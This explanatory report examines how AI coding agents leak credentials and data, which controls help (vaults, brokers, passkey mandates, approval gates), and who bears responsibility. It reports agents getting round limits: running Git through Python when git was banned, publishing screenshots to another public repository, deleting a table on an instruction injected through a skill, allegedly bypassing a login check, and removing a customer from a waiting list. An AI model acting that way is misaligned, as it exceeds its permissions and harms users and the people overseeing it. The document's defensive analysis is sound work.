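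On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments from inside the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. One used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each check in advance:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it contained no key.
- None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
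- Three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no sign of the key. This suggests that the vault doesn't attach the key to requests to other addresses.
- OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of a key, so the vault hadn't reused the GitHub one there.
- Two addresses that can give cloud programs temporary credentials didn't respond.

All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the request to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header (a labelled line sent with the request) and FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this failure, but they scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, and the failure doesn't seem to be among the 16 checks. The key didn't leak, but an employee whose connector fails may paste the key into the chat to finish the job.

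The researchers also used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The score for finding a credential in the agent's environment fell from 20 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't reduce what the key allows. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, which looks optimistic because the vault can't stop an employee from pasting one. The researchers recommend a separate filter for that.

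The experiments show that the basic mechanism worked for one service on one day. They followed a fixed list of checks, so they don't show what an agent would do if it tried hard to get past an obstacle. The researchers didn't test redirects, in which a website passes a request on to another address, or verify how the vault encrypts its keys. They write that the most valuable next step would be to test a system that uses a vault on an established benchmark of attacks on agents.

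### A passkey for agents

A broker's key is still a string that anyone can use if it escapes. *Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 paper by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, proposes replacing such strings with keys that stay inside a security chip. Ganesan identifies four weaknesses in how agents sign in today:

- Readable secrets: the agent can read the credentials it uses.
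- Safeguards inside the agent: text that misleads the agent can also get it to switch off its own protections.
- Over-broad scope: a credential allows more than the task needs and lasts longer.
- Missing attribution: a service can't tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

The proposal builds on passkeys, which many people already use instead of passwords. The user's device stores a private key and proves it has the key by signing a one-time challenge, so the key never leaves the device. A person has to approve each use, which doesn't suit an agent working alone.

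In Ganesan's design, a separate program uses the chip to create one key for each service. The employee uses an ordinary passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the services the agent may use, the permitted actions and an expiry date. For routine actions, the program checks the mandate and signs the agent's request. For risky ones, such as publishing a software package, it first sends a description of the action to the employee's phone. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

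The model can't choose which website receives the signature, because the program that launches the agent reads the address from the live connection. The service also registers the agent's key separately from the employee's login, so its logs could show which one was used, unlike most of the logs described in the previous section.

Nobody has tested the design. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements, but he judges that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. All five involved an attacker, so they provide little evidence about agents that publish material during ordinary work. The design also needs services to accept the new signatures, and it falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens for those that don't.

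### What the agent can still publish

Keeping the key from the agent closes some of the routes described in earlier sections and leaves others open:

| What the agent does | Does a broker prevent the leak? |
|---|---|
| Sends an environment file to the model's provider | Yes, if nobody has left keys in the file |
| Writes a key into code and publishes it | Yes, unless the user pasted the key into the request |
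| Enters stored passwords in a web form | Yes, if only the broker holds them |
| Publishes a screenshot of a billing page | No |
| Copies a customer's record into public notes | No |
| Exports a database to an outside bucket | Only if the broker refuses the export |

A simple broker would not have kept the screenshots that Glow found from becoming public. The agents needed to use a GitHub login that could create a public repository, but they didn't need to see it. A broker would have hidden the login by adding the key to an agent's request, but it would still have let the agent create the repository and publish the screenshots.

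A broker with stricter rules could block the creation of public repositories, and Ganesan's mandate could too if the employee left that action out. But such rules apply to actions, and the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the content. An agent that is allowed to comment on a public bug report can paste a customer's address into the comment. The limit on request size in *Caging the Agents* might stop an export of the whole customer database, but one record would fit within it.

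### Instructions, access limits and approval

Companies can also tell the agent what not to publish, limit what it can reach, or require a person's approval before anything becomes public.

Written instructions are the easiest control to set up, but agents don't follow them reliably. Vyskočil and colleagues give no failure rate, but they report from their own experience and other users' accounts that agents only sometimes follow instructions. An agent may apologise for breaking a rule and break it again shortly afterwards. An instruction also covers only what its author thought of. In Glow's Minesweeper test, a rule required the agent to keep the screenshots out of the project's repository, and the agent complied by publishing them in another repository.

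Technical limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but some are easy to get around. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that weren't allowed to run the `git` command but used Git through a Python script. They recommend running the agent in a container, a closed-off environment that contains only the files it needs. They first thought a container would be enough, but soon added a firewall, a broker for credentials and a local copy of the code repository. Their system, Terok, combines all four. They explain which risks each part should reduce, but don't measure how many leaks it prevents.

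Restricting what an agent can read can't protect material it needs for its task, such as a billing page it has to check. A firewall that allows GitHub has the same problem with personal repositories as the web filters in the previous section.

Approval before publication can catch the remaining cases if the reviewer looks carefully. Vyskočil and colleagues expect people who must approve every command to end up allowing everything. Terok requires less attention because the user reviews the result only once, before sending it to the real repository. Until then, the agent can save and upload to the local copy as often as it likes. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review isn't easy. Ganesan also limits approvals, requiring them only for risky actions, but says that only user studies can show whether people read the requests carefully. Nobody seems to have measured yet how often a reviewer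 stops an agent's harmful upload.

The agent must also be unable to publish without the approval. Help Net Security quotes Glow as saying that most agents have a setting that prevents them from working unattended, and that the security team should control it rather than leave it to each developer. A broker that holds the only GitHub login can enforce approval more firmly. Some image-hosting sites need no login, so the company would have to block those with a firewall.

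The wording of the approval request probably matters a lot. A developer might approve "create repository pr-assets" without thinking, but would be much less likely to approve the same action by mistake if the request said "Publish two screenshots from a private project, under your personal account, where anyone can see them."

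## Who is responsible when an agent leaks a credential

To assign responsibility for a leak, an employer has to know who did what, and the usual records often don't show it. When an agent uses an employee's login, the service's audit log records the action under the employee's name. Suppose a public repository appears under a developer's username. The developer may have created it by hand or told an agent to create it, or the agent may have chosen that step while the developer was away. The log entry could look the same in all three cases, yet an employer would probably treat a deliberate upload as misconduct and an unattended agent's choice as a problem with its settings.

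### What each kind of login can prove

*Agent Authenticator* lists this missing attribution as one of four weaknesses in how agents sign in. Shared logins make the problem worse. Migdal (2026), in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, describes a staged demonstration by the vendor Eve Security in which a developer asked a coding agent to complete a ticket. The agent loaded a skill containing an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims, and did so. Migdal points out that database permissions usually belong to a service account, which doesn't show whether a human, a script or a model is using it. The database's log would therefore identify the account, but not whoever made the mistake of putting that instruction in the skill.

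Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that shared secrets are common in agent tooling. It counts a secret as shared if more than one user knows it or if it is stored in more than one place. Okta sells the delegated logins it recommends instead, but it is still true that if five employees' agents use the same key, the log can't show whose agent leaked the data.

A company can give the agent its own account or key, so that the log shows which actions were the agent's. This works only if the agent can't read the employee's login and the employee can't read the agent's key. Otherwise, one could act as the other. The log also doesn't show who gave the agent its task.

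A delegated token can name both. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent's token names only the employee, so the service can't tell them apart. With delegation, the token names the employee as the subject, meaning the person the agent works for, and the agent as the actor. A simplified token for an employee called Maria might contain:

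```
{
  "sub": "maria@acme.example",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "scope": "repo:read"
}
```

If the service records both names, an investigator can show that this agent made the request on Maria's behalf, but not whether Maria wanted that particular step. Ganesan's design in *Agent Authenticator* would narrow this gap with two marks in each signed request. One means that the action is within the limits the employee signed in advance, and the other that a human approved this specific action. The approval includes the human's signature over the details of the action, so nobody could reuse it for a different one.

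| What the agent signs in with | Who appears in the log | What an investigator can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's login | The employee | Someone or something with that login acted | Whether it was the employee or an agent |
| A shared service account | The account | A holder of the key acted | Which employee's agent it was, if any |
| The agent's own account | The agent | The agent's credential made the request | Who gave the agent the task |
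| A delegated token | The employee and the agent | The agent acted on the employee's behalf | Whether the employee wanted this step |
| A delegated token with a signed approval | Both, with the approval | The employee approved this action | Whether the employee read the request carefully |

The agent's session record can often explain a step, but the employee or the agent can edit it. In Ganesan's untested design, the program that holds the keys would keep a separate record of every action it signs or refuses. Each entry would name the agent, the human who set its limits, the action, the target and the outcome. It would also contain a fingerprint of the previous entry, so deleting an entry would leave a visible break, and the services would receive the latest fingerprint with each request. An administrator could still switch the program off, but this would leave a visible gap in the record.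 Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, would appear only as reports from the agent's own software.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Even a complete record does not settle what "responsible" means. It can mean having to act now, answering to the employer, bearing the cost under a contract, or being liable in law, and these often fall to different people.

In the opening example, an agent published a note containing the key to the sales database. The database's administrator, who did nothing wrong, has to cancel the key. The employee who asked for the note has to explain the leak to a manager. The company's contract with the AI provider probably makes the company bear the loss. If a stranger used the key to read customers' records, the regulator will contact the company, because the company chose to collect the records and decided how to use them.

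### Who has to act now

The person who can cancel the credential should do so before anyone discusses blame. If the credential is on a page in an employee's personal account, the employee usually has to delete the page, because the company can't. Both steps depend on somebody reporting the leak. An employee who expects to lose their job may quietly delete the page and leave the credential working, so an employer has a practical reason not to punish employees who promptly report honest mistakes.

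Companies can have the same incentive to stay silent. According to The Vanguard USA, the founder of an IT consultancy told Wired that contractors may fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach.

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that controls personal data must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach under the GDPR, so a leak by an agent can qualify without an attacker. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 normally requires the organisation to tell them too.

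Deciding whether to notify is harder after a key leaks than after a customer list leaks, because the key usually isn't personal data but may give access to a database that contains it. The company must determine whether anyone could have used the key to reach that data, and whether anyone did. Complete logs showing no unfamiliar use would support a decision not to notify. If the company never turned on the relevant logs, it can't show that nobody read the records.

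Suppose an agent publishes such a key on Monday, and the employee notices on Tuesday but tells nobody. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the security team confirms that a stranger has downloaded customer records. If the deadline is counted from then, the company has until 9 a.m. on Saturday, because weekends count. It can send a first notice with the facts it has and add the rest later. A regulator might argue that the company was aware on Tuesday, or should have been, which is another reason to make reporting easy for employees.

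Under the GDPR, a company that handles data for a client must instead tell that client about a breach without undue delay. The manufacturer in Glow's screenshot study might have had this duty to the utility company if it held the billing records on the utility's behalf and they named individual customers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for notifying regulators to 96 hours and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which rules are in force when a leak happens.

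Other deadlines do not concern personal data. IBTimes UK identifies the 72-hour rule in the alleged Accenture incident as DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in US defence contracts. Contractors subject to it must report incidents that affect some of their own systems, protected defence information, or their ability to provide critical support. Even if Wired's sources are right about what happened, someone would still have to establish that the contract included the clause and that the clause covered the system.

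### Who answers to the employer

Whether an employee should face discipline depends mostly on what they knew and could control. An employee who gives an agent an administrator password despite a clear ban has a weak defence. One whose agent created a public repository during an approved task has a much stronger defence, especially if nobody had told them the agent could do that.

Australian government agencies must settle part of this question in advance. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires them to define what each agent does and assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. This at least prevents people from blaming the agent afterwards. But an agency could comply on paper by naming the most junior user, who may have no power to change the agent's permissions. Accountability is fairer and more useful when the accountable person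 can change them.

An employer also can't always recover the cost of a leak from the employee. German courts, for example, generally don't make employees pay for damage caused by slight negligence. They split the cost between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and usually make the employee pay all of it only for gross negligence or intent.

### Who bears the risk under a contract

AI providers' standard terms commonly make customers responsible for the material they submit and for checking the results. The terms also tend to disclaim any guarantee of correct results and to cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. If a provider promises to cover legal claims against a customer, the promise usually concerns copyright in the output and would not cover a key the customer leaked.

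The limit on a provider's liability can be far below the customer's loss. A team of 20 paying $100 a month each spends $24,000 a year. Suppose a thief used the team's leaked key to run up a bill the size of METR's $600,000 loss. Even if the provider were liable, a limit of one year's fees would cap its payment at 4% of the bill.

Terms written for chatbots may refer only to inputs and outputs, so how they apply when an agent creates a repository or sends a file is less clear. An employer should check whether the terms mention actions before a dispute begins. The version in force on the day of the leak normally applies.

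Anthropic's response to the Accenture allegation shows how a provider may rely on its terms. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic pointed Wired to its usage policy, which bars users from evading login systems or other security controls without permission. That rule would apply fairly directly to a contractor who knowingly used an agent to bypass a login check. It is a weaker answer if the agent bypassed the check by itself, since the user may not have known.

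The employer has fewer rights if the employee used a personal account. It may have nobody to claim against, and it may lack the data-processing agreement that the GDPR requires when a provider handles personal data for a company. GitHub's terms make the account holder responsible for what happens under the account, so an employee whose agent publishes company files to a personal GitHub account could have obligations to GitHub as well as to the employer.

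A company's largest cost from a leak may come from breaking its promises to its own clients. If it has agreed to keep a client's records confidential, it will usually be in breach whether an employee, an agent or a contractor published them.

### Who is liable in law

In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs. An employee who asks an agent to prepare a code review is doing the employer's work, even if the agent does it badly.

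An employer isn't always liable for an employee's deliberate leak. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge and so wasn't acting in the course of his work. An employer can't easily rely on that reasoning if the leak came from an ordinary work task.

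An employer can also be liable for its own failures, such as poor security. In a 2024 case about unwanted marketing, the EU's highest court decided that a company can't avoid paying compensation under the GDPR merely by saying that someone under its authority ignored its instructions. The court would probably reject the same defence from an employer whose only safeguard against an agent's leak was a line in the staff handbook.

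A claim against the tool's maker is harder. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost private data. A breach of privacy or a company's purely financial loss isn't enough by itself, so a company would normally have to rely on its contract or prove negligence.

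The agent can't be liable, because it has no legal personality and no money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned advice to a customer rather than a leak, but another court seems unlikely to accept the same argument about an agent.

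### How much the user can be expected to check

The case for holding the user responsible is that they chose to delegate the task, know better than the agent which material is confidential, and are often the only human who could notice a mistake before it does harm. Checking can be as quick as asking the agent before closing a session, "Which files did you upload, where are they, and who can open them?"

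In practice, people often don't think about security. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The developers could add a page for updating user profiles, start a new project or repair a function that mixed up users' files. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task raised a security issue that a careful developer might notice.

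None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the agent, even though they had just spent part of the session discussing it. Only two found a problem nobody had pointed out. One saw that the agent's code would let anyone edit another user's profile. The other finished the repair, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a risk he hadn't considered.

Those two developers were in different experience groups, and the people who missed problems were spread across the groups. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of experience. The study is also inconsistent in one passage, which reports that 12 of the 14 left security out of their first requests. That figure may be a mix-up with the 12 who found no unstated problem.

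The study has other limitations. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, and no participant had more than five years' experience. One developer said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't have been at work. The study also concerned flaws in code, not credentials that an agent sends elsewhere. But developers who miss problems in code they asked for would probably also miss a public repository that the agent created as a side effect.

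Bappy and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how companies design and adopt the tools, not ignorance or carelessness. Their study can't establish this, because it used one tool and had no comparison group. But an earlier experiment they cite, in which security prompts and warnings reduced developers' use of insecure code, supports part of their argument.

Without formal guidance from their employers, some participants had found their own safeguards. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want, and another preferred to approve each change separately. One developer complained that executives were pushing AI adoption without understanding the risks. If that is common, an employer who blames the user for not checking has also failed to train people or give them time to check.

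### What the employer controls

The employer decides which data a login can access, which agents staff may use and whether those agents can publish without approval. This supports Glow's view that the security team should control the agent's settings. The team can set a rule once for everyone. Otherwise, each developer would have to find the right option and leave it on.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, largely supports this view. The NSA (2026), the US intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity, announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies co-wrote it. The full text is on the Australian Signals Directorate's website.

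The agencies identify five groups of risks: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. On accountability, they warn that long chains of actions and fragmented logs can make it hard to find the cause of an error. Repeating the request may not reveal the cause, because the agent may act differently the second time.

Several recommendations bear directly on leaked credentials:

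- Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and companies should deny access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry.
- The people who design or run a system should decide which actions need human approval, instead of leaving this to the agent.
- A human should approve actions where a mistake would be costly, and the agencies include sending data out of the network among their examples.
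- By default, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.
- Agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs.
- An organisation's policies should define legal accountability and who owns the risk.

The registry would do little about an agent that an employee runs on a laptop with their own login, because the service can identify only the employee. To catch such an agent, the employer would also have to control which programs can use that login. The guidance has sections for developers, vendors and operators of agentic systems, but none for an employee who downloads an agent and uses it.

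The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many coding agents already run in environments that contain production passwords and customer records, so a company that followed this advice literally would have to change a lot. The agencies want organisations to assign accountability but don't say how to divide it between the user, the employer and the vendor.

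The guidance isn't law. But in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects more compliance demands and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. After a leak, a client's lawyer might well use the guidance to argue that the employer should have known what precautions to take.

An employer can't configure an agent in an employee's personal account or foresee every way a credential could leak. If the approved tools don't let people finish their work, some will look for others.

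### What the tool maker decides for everyone

A default affects every user who never changes it, and only the maker can change it for everyone at once. The maker can therefore often prevent a leak with less effort than thousands of employers. For example, a developer who selects "don't ask again" in Claude Code is trying to avoid another interruption, and may not expect the program to save a password along with the command.

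Anthropic's Boris Cherny attributed the exposed settings files to people creating them by hand, but Cybernews quotes Anthropic's team as "looking into what we can do to prevent this". The second response seems better, because even if a user committed the file, Anthropic could have removed recognisable passwords from the saved command.

Agent makers can reply that they don't know which of a customer's files are confidential, and that they already offer a mode in which the user approves each step. Stricter defaults can also backfire, because people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. That is a good argument against asking about everything, but it is less convincing for a rare and serious action such as publishing files from a private project, where one clear question would interrupt few people.

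The maker also bears more responsibility once it knows about a problem. An unusual workaround may be hard to predict the first time, but after researchers have documented it at hundreds of companies, it is reasonable to expect the maker to test for it.

### Why the agent should stop, ask and report

An agent that meets an obstacle should stop if the only way past it would expose private material. It should tell the user what it couldn't do and, if it has already exposed something, exactly what and where. In the NordLayer .env case, the assistant's recommendation to replace the credentials was useful but late.

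The same behaviour causes harm outside companies. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a booking but hadn't explicitly approved either step, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. The agency treats this as an example of the unintended behaviour described in the joint guidance.

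Saying that the agent should have asked describes good behaviour, but it doesn't identify anyone the injured party can hold responsible. The maker has to train the agent to ask, the employer has to set it up so that it can't continue without an answer, and the user has to be available to reply.

### An employee who wanted another way in

Responsibility in NordLayer's second case is less one-sided than the headline suggests. TechRadar reports that an employee wanted an AI assistant to get information from Confluence, which companies use for internal documents. The company's approved MCP connection didn't seem to open the pages. The employee asked whether an API token might work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

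In TechRadar's account, the employee suggested the way around the restriction, although the headline says that agents got around corporate protections. The assistant should arguably have asked whether the restriction was deliberate, but the employee was in a better position to find out and could have asked whoever managed the connection.

It isn't clear how serious this was. A Confluence token normally can't open more than the person who created it can, so the employee may already have been able to read the pages in a browser. The token may have bypassed a restriction meant to keep those pages away from an AI service, or it may only have worked around a badly configured connection. TechRadar doesn't say which. It doesn't report that any page or credential became public, but the new token was another credential that an agent could leak.

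Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer argues that security controls cover only the cases someone foresaw, and that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody trained them as employees. This explains why the assistant helped. TechRadar addresses the employee's motive, which Noreika's argument leaves out, by advising companies to offer approved routes as well as restrictions.

### The four cases side by side

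The table applies the same questions to the main cases. The entries for Accenture describe what Wired's sources alleged, which Accenture disputes.

| | The .env file | Public screenshots | The Pentagon network | The Confluence pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent access? | The engineer, and whoever wrote the project's instructions | The developer, through a GitHub login that could create public repositories | The contractor | The employee, through a new token |
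| Who chose the destination? | Whoever chose the AI service | Often the agent, sometimes a developer who installed gitshot | Unclear, perhaps the agent or an attacker | The employee, if they chose the AI service |
| Who could have known? | The engineer, from the agent's output, and the author of the instructions | The developer or a reviewer, by checking the image's address | The contractor, and anyone monitoring the network's traffic | The employee, who knew that the approved connection didn't open the pages |
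| Who could have stopped it? | The employer, by keeping production passwords out of the file | The employer, by requiring approval for public repositories, and the agent, by asking | The contractor, Accenture and the Pentagon | The employee, by asking for access, and the employer, by controlling new tokens |

The user's share of responsibility is largest when the user knew about the barrier and helped the agent get past it. The Confluence employee did this, and so did the Accenture contractor if the allegation is true. The Vanguard USA reports that Defense Department staff currently may not use Claude, but doesn't say whether that ban applied to the contractor when the agent was running.

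The developers in the screenshot cases have a stronger defence. They asked for evidence that a change worked and saw pictures that appeared to be inside a private page. A developer who looked closely could have discovered that they were not, but the agent had not hidden anything obvious or broken anything. The employer and the makers of the tools had better opportunities than the developer to prevent these leaks.

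In the .env case, responsibility changed over time. During the first session, the engineer may have just followed the project's instructions, and the person who wrote them had more reason to notice the danger. Once the assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets, anyone who read the message had reason to report it and correct the instructions. TechRadar doesn't say when in the three weeks the message appeared or whether the engineer read it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the exposure the engineer could have prevented.
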